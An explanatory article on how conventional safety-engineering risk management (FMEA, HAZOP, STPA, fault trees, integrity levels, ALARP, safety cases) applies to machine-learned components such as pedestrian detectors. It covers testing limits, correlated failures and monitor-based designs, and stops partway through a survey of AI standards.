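# Risk management frameworks for AI systems in safety-critical engineering

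## Conventional engineering risk management and what a learned component is

Risk management in safety-critical engineering means finding out how a machine could harm people, judging how likely and how severe each harm would be, and changing the machine or its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers practise it wherever a malfunction can kill, such as in aircraft, cars, railway signalling, chemical plants, radiotherapy machines and nuclear reactors. It has worked well in aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

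Engineers developed these methods for machines whose behaviour was specified in advance in a mechanical drawing, circuit or program. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. Examples include the software that picks out pedestrians in a car's camera image and the software that marks suspicious areas on a medical scan. Such components became practical after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network with many layers, far outdid earlier programs at recognising objects in photographs. It is still unclear how much of the older practice works for machines with learned components, what engineers must add to it, and whether tools that explain a model's output help them find hazards. The evidence on these questions is uneven.

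### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm means injury to people, or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because someone could slip on it and fall. For a car with automatic braking, a typical hazard is failing to brake for a pedestrian.

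Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This lets engineers compare a reactor meltdown, which is very rare and catastrophic, with car crashes, which are common and mostly moderate. In a course text, Lundteigen (2026, in *Functional Safety*) writes the risk of event *i* as *F_i* × *C_i*, where *F_i* is the frequency of the event and *C_i* is the list of its possible consequences. One event can have several consequences. For example, if the door of a washing machine opens while the drum is turning, the result may be water on the floor or a crushed hand.

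Under these definitions, a system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates, even if some risk remains. That level depends on the setting, and the National Academies point out that the tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military use.

### The loop

Engineers identify hazards, estimate the risk of each, compare it with a limit, reduce it where it is too high, and monitor the remaining risk. They repeat the process using what they learn from monitoring. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, divides this process into sixteen phases, from a plant's initial concept to its decommissioning. The standard was first published in 1998, and its current edition dates from 2010. Several industries have derived their own standards from it, including ISO 26262 for road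 vehicles.

An example from Lundteigen's text follows one full cycle of risk management. The hazard is pressure above the design limit in a tank. Engineers estimate that without protection this will happen once in five years. The owner tolerates it once in 10,000 years, so protection has to make it 2,000 times rarer. One automatic shutdown function could do that alone if it failed less than once in 2,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the function has to act. Alternatively, engineers could combine a shutdown function that fails once in 100 demands with a separate safety device that fails once in 20, since 100 × 20 = 2,000. This pair is cheaper, but it provides enough protection only if a fault in one device does not affect the other.

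Monitoring then lasts as long as the plant runs, often ten to thirty years. Staff record each failure, separate the dangerous ones from the harmless, and use these records to recalculate the failure probability. If it is too high, they test the equipment more often. This shortens the time a hidden fault can go undetected but, as Lundteigen notes, does not make the equipment more reliable. Changes to the system also reopen the analysis. Even a new setpoint, the pressure at which a shutdown starts, may require the team to revisit the original hazard assessment.

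### Methods for finding hazards

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. A team lists the parts of a system, asks how each part can fail, and traces each failure to its effect on the whole. It then multiplies scores for likelihood and severity to decide what to fix first. In a worked table by Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a pressure sensor that reads too low scores 21 (likelihood 3, severity 7), and one that gives no reading scores 12 (likelihood 4, severity 3). The low reading is more severe because a badly calibrated sensor keeps sending plausible numbers, so the shutdown comes late or not at all, whereas a broken cable raises an alarm. Khlaaf (2023) stresses in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA covers defects in components and so misses failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

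A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a workshop that examines a design section by section. The participants combine a property of the process, such as flow, pressure or temperature, with a guideword such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", and ask what each deviation would lead to. For "more pressure" in a vessel that separates gas from liquid, they might record that the outlet valve closes by mistake, the pressure rises and the vessel explodes. The team notes the existing protection, scores frequency and severity, and names a person to follow up. Engineers devised the method for chemical plants, but it suits almost anything that flows, including data moving through software.

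System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, examines how a system is controlled rather than how its parts fail. Analysts draw the system as a set of human and automatic controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask whether it would be unsafe for the controller to withhold it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or end it too soon. They turn each unsafe control action into a design constraint, such as that the brake must not release while an obstacle is within stopping distance. Because the method does not depend on a part failing, Lundteigen considers such control diagrams better suited to unwanted behaviour that emerges in software-heavy systems.

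*System Reliability Theory* (Rausand, 2005) describes fault tree analysis as a top-down method in which the analyst picks one undesirable event, the TOP event, and works out all the ways it can happen. Logic gates join the causes. Any one cause is enough at an OR gate, so the probabilities roughly add if they are small. All the causes must occur together at an AND gate, so their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

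### A fault tree for an emergency brake

Suppose an emergency brake has two obstacle sensors, A and B, and a signal from either one applies the brake. The TOP event is that an obstacle lies ahead and neither sensor reports it. Under it stands one AND gate with two causes, "A fails" and "B fails". Each sensor fails once in 1,000 demands, and the sensors are independent. Then

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) = 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

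A second sensor no better than the first makes the failure a thousand times rarer only if the two fail independently. Rausand's slides for *System Reliability Theory* warn that this assumption is not always realistic. When several devices fail together for a shared reason, engineers call it a common cause failure. Lundteigen's example is a pair of shutdown valves that both stick because both have the same undersized actuator. Engineers usually correct for this by assigning a fraction of all failures to shared causes. If one in twenty of each sensor's failures had a shared cause, such as mud across the front of the car, the brake would miss an obstacle about once in 20,000 demands instead of once in a million. The problem is worse for learned sensors, because two models with similar training data may well miss the same obstacles.

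### Random failures, systematic faults and integrity levels

The figure of one failure in 1,000 demands makes sense for parts that wear out. Metal fatigues and contacts corrode. Nobody can say when a given part will fail, but a large number of them will fail at a steady, measurable rate. IEC 61508 and its sector standards call these random hardware failures. A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from an existing fault in the design, software, installation or operating procedure. It recurs whenever the same conditions recur, and only a change to the design or procedure removes it. For example, a smoke detector on the wrong wall may never detect smoke, even though the device works perfectly.

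Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Khlaaf argues that measuring software by random failure rates is therefore technically infeasible and draws attention away from the design errors that cause the failures. In practice, however, Lundteigen expects systematic faults to contribute more than random ones to the failures that plants record in service. Maintenance staff often repair a systematic fault without removing its cause, so it recurs irregularly and is still counted in the failure statistics.

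In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) go further and claim that no accident of a modern aircraft has been caused by software that departed from its safety requirements. They attribute the failures to requirements that did not cover every hazard, and cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. This is the judgement of two experienced practitioners, not a statistical study. If they are right, deciding what the machine should do was already the hardest part of conventional safety work.

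IEC 61508 deals with both kinds of failure through the safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that set how reliable a safety function must be. Each grade has a numerical band. The band limits dangerous failures per hour for functions that run continuously or must act at least once a year on average, and the probability of failure on demand for functions that must act less often.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Probability of failure on demand |
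|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ |

At the weak end of SIL 1, a continuously operating function fails dangerously about once in 11 years, compared with about once in 11,000 years at the weak end of SIL 4. The on-demand column also shows how much a function reduces risk. SIL 2 means a reduction by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, according to *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) from the 61508 Association, an industry group. HSE allows no claim below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for systems in continuous or high-demand operation.

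The brake's failure probability of one in a million is a tenth of the lower limit of the strictest on-demand band. Lundteigen advises treating any target below 10⁻⁵ as unrealistic and redesigning. An engineer who got such a result from two ordinary sensors would be wise to check for a shared cause of failure before believing it.

Systematic faults have no dependable rate, so a SIL addresses them by prescribing how engineers should work. The higher the level, the stricter the demands on documentation, reviews, programming languages and testing. For example, the standard highly recommends automatic checks for error-prone constructions in program code at SIL 3 and 4, but makes no recommendation about them at SIL 1 and 2. The reasoning is that a careful process leaves fewer faults, which is plausible, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from the process used.

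### ALARP and the safety case

A numerical target specifies what one safety function must achieve. To judge whether the whole machine is safe enough, British practice uses a test called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which sorts risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefit. A risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable, and nobody expects further work on it. Between the two limits, the owner may run the risk only after reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

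The meaning of "reasonably practicable" goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. An owner may leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it requires are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would avert. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure's benefits must at least equal its costs, but under ALARP a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth in money. The larger the initial risk, the greater the excess an owner must accept.

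Inspectors usually judge whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) by comparing the owner's precautions with recognised good practice, rather than by calculation. If a technology is too new to have its own established good practice, the owner follows whatever good practice applies and then argues from first principles about what more to do. Anyone who puts a learned component into a safety function will probably have to do this. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has been reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors since at least June 2025, but does not intend to change the framework's underlying principles.

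The safety case is a document that brings all this together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one top-level claim, for example that a delivery vehicle is safe enough on the roads of a particular site below 30 km/h, and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence such as a fault tree, test records or a log of failures. The argument applies only to the stated use, so it no longer holds if the same vehicle is moved to a public street.

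Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, list eight steps, ending with the safety case. Engineers first describe the environment, state what the system is to do there, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements cover every hazard, specify how the system will work, and verify that the finished system meets its requirements. They argue that a learned component causes trouble mainly in specification and verification, because engineers do not know in detail how it works.

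### How a learned component comes about

Most learned components that interpret images are trained by supervised learning. Developers collect examples and label each one with the answer they want. For a pedestrian detector, the examples are road images in which people have marked every pedestrian. The model is usually a deep neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, or weights. The weights start out more or less arbitrary, and so do the model's answers. A training program feeds in an image, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like, so the only specification is the choice of examples and labels.

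Supervised training is the natural example for cameras and scanners, but there are other kinds. In reinforcement learning, which suits controllers, a program tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

To test the detector, developers run it on labelled images kept out of training and count the errors. The output is normally a score, and the developers choose a threshold above which the detector reports a pedestrian. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false alarms. False alarms can also cause harm, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. If the test images show 2,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 20, its miss rate is 1 per cent.

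That figure is an average over one collection of images, so it can hide a much higher miss rate in some conditions. If 100 of the 2,000 pedestrians appear at dusk and all 20 misses are among them, the detector misses one person in five at dusk, although the overall rate is still 1 per cent. The figure also does not apply to a city, season or camera that the collection does not represent. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, so the detector gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, and it will miss the same pedestrian if the same dusk scene recurs.

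### Functional insufficiency and triggering conditions

On a winter afternoon, glare from a low sun behind a person crossing the road can wash out the person's outline, so that such a detector's score falls just under the threshold and the car does not brake. The lens is clean, the processor runs normally, and the software does what its training made it do. An FMEA that covered only how each part could break would omit this failure.

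Engineers call the detector's weakness with faint outlines a functional insufficiency, which is a limit of a function that can cause harm even though nothing in it is broken. The low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. Harm also requires a person in the car's path and a driver who does not intervene. A cracked lens that blurred the same image would be an ordinary fault, which conventional functional safety would address.

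Each element has its own remedy. Developers can reduce the insufficiency by training on more images of backlit people, or avoid the triggering condition by barring use of the function when the sun is low. They can also add a sensor that does not depend on light. The automotive standard ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses risks of this kind. The National Academies describe these risks as arising when a system operates as intended but meets situations beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways.

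Conventional sensors also have functional insufficiencies, but their designers generally know the physical principle involved and can work out from it where the sensor will fail. The limits of a trained network depend on millions of weights and are harder to work out. Much of the work that learned components add is finding these limits before they cause an accident. The added work also includes applying newer standards that explicitly address AI.

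### Explanation tools

One proposal for finding those limits is to examine what the model relies on. Explanation tools show what a model's output depended on, and they fall into four families. Attribution methods score each input feature or pixel by its influence on an output, and often display the scores as a coloured map over the image. Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a slightly darker coat that would have caused the detector to miss the pedestrian. Concept-based tools describe the model's behaviour in terms that people use, for instance by measuring how strongly "wheels" or "shadow" affects the answer. The fourth family is models that are readable by design, such as a short decision tree or a points table, which need no separate tool because an engineer can follow every step from input to output.

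## Theory: which assumptions of conventional risk management fail

Conventional risk management depends on five assumptions about a component: its specification is complete, engineers can inspect its code, its failures trace back to faults, redundant channels fail independently, and evidence stays valid after a change. Conventional software already weakens most of these assumptions, so the important question is how much more machine learning weakens each one.

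| Assumption | Conventional software | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Complete specification | Engineers write it out, but may overlook hazards | Examples replace it and never cover every input |
| Inspectable code | Largely holds | Holds for the program that runs the model, not for the weights |
| Failures trace back to faults | Holds, though the search may be long | Holds sometimes for the data, rarely for anything inside the model |
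| Independent redundant channels | Fails for separately written programs | Fails, and shared training data probably make it worse |
| Evidence stays valid after a change | Holds in part, if the change is small and confined | Mostly fails, because retraining can alter the whole function |

### A complete specification

A tester can check each output of a conventional component against a written specification. For a learned component, the training examples serve as the specification. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, such as every camera image with every scan from a lidar (a laser distance sensor). Safety therefore depends on smoothness, which means that when an input falls between two training examples, the output should fall between their labels.

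Neural networks do not reliably give similar outputs for similar inputs, and a slight change in the input can produce a sharply different output. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) traces this weakness to the same flexibility that lets them approximate almost any relation between input and output. On RobustBench, a public benchmark for image classifiers under deliberate attack, the best accuracy is not much above 70 per cent, according to the National Academies. A car will rarely meet such an attack, but the result means that a correct answer on one image guarantees little about very similar images. The output of conventional programs can also change abruptly, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warns against assuming continuity when validating them. However, a rule written by a programmer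 at least covers the cases between those tested.

Training examples can also specify the wrong thing. Developers found that a system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. If an annotator forgets to draw a box around a pedestrian, that mistake becomes part of the specification.

The National Academies suggest narrowing the gap with a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario, designers state how much data the component needs and how that data must vary. Several teams can do this separately, and close agreement between them suggests that the requirements are sound. Reviewers can criticise these stated requirements, which a folder of images lacks, but the catalogue still does not define what counts as a pedestrian.

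### Code that engineers can inspect

The aircraft industry verifies its software by fairly elementary methods, mainly code reviews, tests and static analysis (automatic checking of code without running it). According to Bloomfield and Rushby, these methods are slow and expensive but work because engineers understand how the program behaves in every circumstance, which is seldom possible with learned behaviour.

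An engineer can print all the weights, but no single weight corresponds to a requirement, and the largest models have up to trillions of them. Inspection still works for the ordinary program that loads the weights and does the multiplication, so this assumption fails only for the trained part, which decides whether the car brakes.

Mathematical proof is a limited substitute for inspection. Researchers can prove for some networks that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the answer, but the National Academies object that these proofs cover only very restricted kinds of change and that the methods do not scale to large networks. That leaves testing, where boundary-value analysis, a standard technique, also loses much of its use. Testers using this technique concentrate on the edges of each input range, for instance temperatures just below and just above a shutdown limit. *Sources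 of Risk of AI Systems* (2022), from the German occupational-safety institute IFA, describes this as relatively easy for conventional software and difficult for AI, because the space of possible states is so large and complex. The paper recommends simpler models that people can read, from which an engineer can remove a misleading feature by hand, but says they often predict less accurately.

### Failures that trace back to faults

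In the usual terminology, which Khlaaf takes from an international vocabulary of software engineering, a human error puts a fault into the software, and the system fails when it encounters that fault. A programmer debugs the software by reproducing the failure, tracing it back to the faulty line and correcting that line.

When the pedestrian detector performs badly at dusk, no line of code is faulty and no weight is wrong by itself. The cause may still be in the data. The National Academies' list of possible causes includes gaps in the training set, a tendency to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, spurious signals and mistakes by annotators. A developer who suspects a gap can add dusk images and retrain. If the learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the amount of training data, is still rising, more data will probably help.

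Some errors are unavoidable. A distant figure in fog may be ambiguous to any observer, and no camera can see round a corner. Even a team that makes no mistakes will therefore deliver a learned component with a significant error rate, and the rest of the machine has to allow for it. If a car's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down, approach and look again. Conventional safety engineering tries to eliminate uncertainty from the design, but a machine with a learned component has to estimate uncertainty and act on it.

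### Independent redundant channels

The emergency brake from the previous section had two sensors that each failed once in 1,000 demands, and so failed together once in a million if they were independent. Suppose that neural networks trained on the same data now interpret both signals. Each network still misses one obstacle in 1,000, but the second misses 30 per cent of the obstacles that the first misses. Then

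P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses) = 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

If each network fails once in 1,000 demands and 30 per cent of those failures are shared, both fail together 3 times in 10,000 demands, which is 300 times the rate expected if failures were independent. Adding the second network then reduces missed obstacles by a factor of about three instead of a thousand. The 30 per cent is an assumption, but the result does not depend on the exact value. Even a joint failure rate of one in 100,000 would require an overlap of only 1 per cent.

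Two networks' failures can overlap this much even without a common flaw. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version suggests a difficult input and makes a failure of the other more likely. Suppose that two detectors each miss 20 per cent of pedestrians at dusk and none at other times, that dusk accounts for 5 per cent of pedestrians, and that the detectors err independently within the dusk images. Each has an overall miss rate of 1 per cent, so multiplying the averages gives a joint rate of 0.01 per cent. But both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the pedestrians at dusk, or 0.2 per cent of all pedestrians, which is 20 times as many. The second detector misses a fifth of what the first misses, only because dusk is hard for both. Shared gaps and labelling mistakes in the training data would raise the joint rate further.

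Software engineers met this problem long before neural networks became common. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that later experiments by other researchers confirmed this.

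They also calculate how much the assumption of independence matters. In a system where three programs vote on each output, run once a second, and each err once in a million runs, the probability of system failure in an hour is about 10⁻⁸ if their errors are independent. Without independence, it could be anywhere between zero and about one in 100.

At these levels, testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, a single version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

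Redundancy is still worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable overall, but find it very difficult to say by how much. Adding a radar to a camera should help more than adding a second camera network, because poor light does not affect radar. An engineer can include that argument in a safety case, but cannot claim the factor of 1,000.

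### Evidence that stays valid after a change

When engineers replace one module of a conventional program, they can usually see from the code which other modules depend on it and repeat the relevant tests, but this has limits. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may introduce a new fault, and that the possible loss of reliability has no upper limit. In their view, the only way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

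Retraining makes this harder because it can shift every weight at once. A detector that has learned from another 10,000 dusk images may be better at dusk but worse in rain. Nobody can tell from the weights which earlier test results still apply, so the careful course is to repeat all the tests. Developers will have to do this often, since the National Academies say any system in an open environment needs a continuing cycle of detecting new kinds of object, collecting data on them and retraining.

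Evidence can also expire while the component stays exactly the same. The detector that misses 20 per cent of pedestrians at dusk, and none at other times, shows why. Its overall miss rate is the share of pedestrians who appear at dusk multiplied by 20 per cent:

- in the test, where dusk makes up 5 per cent of cases, 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent;
- in use, where dusk makes up 40 per cent of cases, 0.40 × 0.20 = 8 per cent.

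An operator who sends the vehicle out mainly on winter afternoons therefore sees a miss rate eight times the one in the test report, even though the testers measured correctly. Engineers call this mismatch between training data and real conditions distribution shift. The National Academies report that it is frequent in medical imaging, when a system trained on patients at a university hospital is used at a hospital that treats veterans or rural patients. A similar mismatch arises when developers train on simulated scenes because the real situation is too rare or dangerous to record.

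Training helps to create weaknesses in rare conditions because it normally minimises the average error. If dusk accounts for 5 per cent of the examples, poor performance at dusk raises that average only slightly. Developers can counter this by giving errors in dangerous scenarios more weight and by setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario. Separate accuracy figures are also more useful as evidence, because the operator can use them to recalculate the overall rate for any mix of the listed scenarios. The recalculation cannot adjust for a condition that nobody listed, such as glare from wet asphalt, because errors in that condition are not measured separately.

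Conventional software has a milder form of the same weakness. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that no one knows how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another.

### How long a failure-free test must last

Since engineers cannot rely on the specification or on inspection, much of the case for a learned component has to come from tests. In the simplest kind, they treat the component as a black box, run it under realistic conditions, and count the failures, with zero being the best possible result.

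Suppose that a component fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λt). To claim at 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be so long that a component with rate λ would get through it at most one time in twenty:

e^(−λt) ≤ 0.05, so t ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

A common requirement for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. A failure during the test or a change to the software would restart the count or increase the hours required.

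Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion with a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of one in a billion for a whole ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. They calculated that testers would expect to wait about 1.1 million years for one failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging records of six programs, and their estimates of how long the last fault that matters would take to appear ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

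The requirement is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Their own analysis is Bayesian, which means that it starts from what an observer believed before the test and updates that belief with the result. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing, the probability of surviving another *t* hours after *t₀* failure-free hours is

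t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without failure, a system therefore has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another thousand, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving another 9,000. A 1,000-hour test adds almost no evidence for a median life of a million hours, so an observer can justify that figure afterwards only by having believed in roughly a million hours beforehand.

Both papers date from the early 1990s and concern ordinary programs, so none of this is specific to AI. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that Part 3 of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, even though Part 7 acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

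Modest levels of reliability can be enough, however. The formula also works with demands in place of hours, so 3,000 realistic demands without a miss support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. A test track can provide that many. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that doing so is important for showing that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. He worries that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The argument is sound for a function that acts rarely and whose demands testers can reproduce. Realistic demands are harder to produce for a pedestrian detector, because 3,000 demands in daylight do not show how reliably it works at dusk.

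Conventional and learned software thus face the same limit on testing, but engineers have more reason to trust conventional software before testing begins. They can have some confidence in a flight control program if its design is simple, its code is readable and it differs little from a trusted predecessor. Littlewood and Strigini found even these grounds weaker than engineers like to think. For instance, if a development method has succeeded in all of its first ten projects, their formula still gives a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh will fall short. A neural network has no readable program, and a small change from a trusted predecessor is hard to define when retraining can alter everything.

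### Does the difficulty come from AI or from the open road?

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN, Infineon and Deutsche Bahn, argue that safety specialists blame AI for too much. An automated vehicle has to operate in an open environment, where its developers could not foresee every situation even if they wrote all the code by hand. They are objecting to a slogan of the vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman, "Machine Learning breaks the Vee". The Vee is the usual diagram of a development project, with requirements and design on the way down and verification and validation on the way up. In Koopman's view, rigorous requirements and design work gives developers good reason to expect a safe system, and tests then confirm or refute that expectation, but machine learning removes the reason for it. Nolte and colleagues reply that an open environment already removes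 much of that reason.

In one example, a car passes a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If the car is going too fast to stop, the underlying mistake is that nobody specified that people may be in hidden areas. The hazard analysis can find this omission before anyone decides whether to use a neural network. If the developers choose one, the analysis leads to a requirement that the training set contain labelled hidden areas. The automotive document ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes such an analysis of the whole vehicle but does not show how to connect it with the work on the model.

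The position paper uses a hypothetical case study, so it shows that this way of working is possible but not that it makes vehicles safer. Its main argument is still convincing for two of the five assumptions, because a hand-written driving program would also have an incomplete specification, and evidence about it would also lose value when the traffic changed. The National Academies' list of challenges supports this reading, since it includes properties of both the technology and the places where people want to use it.

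In the same paper, however, Nolte and colleagues accept that questions about class labels, the distribution of classes and whether the data cover the input space are very specific to AI, and that the number of parameters makes the model a black box in practice. These difficulties remain even when the environment is closed. For example, a sorting machine in a factory might handle only twelve known parts under constant light. Its engineers could list every situation, but they could not read from the network's weights, as they could from conventional code, how it tells the parts apart or whether it relies on a scratch on the conveyor belt.

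The distinction affects which measures help. Restricting a vehicle to mapped streets and good weather reduces the uncertainty of the environment, whatever software it runs, but does not make the model easier to inspect. Better inspection methods would not help developers notice that they had forgotten pedestrians behind parked vans.

### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Engineers who cannot show that a learned component is safe enough can try to design the machine so that its safety does not depend on that component. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue for this approach in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They accept the limits on testing and conclude that making the AI itself safe requires either understanding how the model works internally or restricting it. But a monitor that blocks every output outside its rules will also block outputs that are better than those the rules allow. They would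 rather leave the AI unrestricted and not rely on it for safety.

In their example, a car uses AI image analysis for several functions. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can depend on it, since an error there is not critical as long as something else prevents collisions. For collision avoidance, they propose radar or lidar with simple rules, and for lane keeping, a cable in the road that the car's sensors can follow.

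Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add AI to an existing plant or vehicle. The safer one is for systems that already have an independent safety function, such as a nuclear plant with a reactor trip system. The AI takes over from the old control program, and a monitor hands control back when the plant's state begins to drift. If both the AI and the monitor fail, the trip system still shuts the plant down, so the engineers only have to show that neither can interfere with it. If the AI misbehaves, it causes unnecessary shutdowns, which Winther and Fredriksen class as a reliability problem rather than a safety problem.

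Where no independent safety function exists, the monitor and the old control program have to ensure safety together. The engineers must then prove three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left defined bounds and hands over control before the state becomes unsafe.
2. The old program can avoid an unsafe state from the point at which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can prevent the old program from doing so.

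Whether the first two claims hold depends mainly on how fast the system's state can change. The monitor may have minutes with a large tank but only a fraction of a second with a car in traffic.

Both designs are attractive because their safety evidence concerns conventional parts, which engineers can specify and inspect. Most of this evidence stays valid when developers retrain the AI. Winther and Fredriksen would even let the AI keep learning during operation.

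Reliability and safety are less separate than they suggest, though, because a protective function can also fail. The pressure tank in the previous section exceeded its limit once in five years, and protection that failed once in 2,000 demands reduced accidents to one in 10,000 years. If a learned controller drove the pressure over the limit once a month, accidents would occur about once in 170 years with the same protection. The safety case therefore needs an upper limit on how often the AI triggers the protection, and that limit is a claim about the AI or the monitor that restrains it.

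A conventional layer also needs something simple to measure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards of this kind where checking a result is easier than producing it, and note that a few temperatures, pressures and flows are enough to show whether a reactor is within safe bounds. A car has no such simple measurement to show that its camera has missed a pedestrian. Radar with simple rules can stop the car for a large object ahead, but if the rules are cautious enough to catch every person, the car may also brake hard for harmless objects. Laying a cable in the road is feasible on a factory site but hardly on a national road network. Winther and Fredriksen acknowledge that AI is sometimes the only realistic option and give autonomous driving as an example.

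In such cases engineers may use the model's own uncertainty to trigger the safe state. For example, a collaborative robot could stop and ask a person to check whenever its classifier is unsure. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* favours models that can report their uncertainty, but cautions that a common measure, an input's distance from the boundary between two classes, means little in regions with few training examples, which is where a warning would be most useful. A separate novelty detector can raise an alarm at unfamiliar inputs, but developers can test it only on novelties they already know. The National Academies stress that nobody can check before deployment whether these resemble those the system will encounter.

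## Standards: what the general and automotive documents add for AI

Standards specify which of the difficulties of training on data a manufacturer has to address and what it has to document, but they do not remove those difficulties. They also matter legally, because product rules usually require manufacturers to work to the state of the art, which Nolte and colleagues describe as some combination of research, standards and industry practice. A company that departs from a published standard therefore needs a convincing reason why the standard does not apply to its product.

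Some documents on AI describe how a company should organise its work, and others describe what its engineers must show about a product.

### Frameworks for organisations

The best-known documents on how organisations should manage AI all date from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, reviews and records a company uses to control its AI work. Outside auditors can certify a company against this standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and groups a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

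A company that follows all three when making a pedestrian detector will have put someone in charge of the detector, recorded its purpose and foreseeable harms, chosen ways to measure its performance, and set dates for review. It will still have to decide for itself how many pedestrians the detector may miss, what light it must work in, how many test images are enough, and whether the car needs a second sensor. Two companies could both follow all three even if one accepted a miss rate of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

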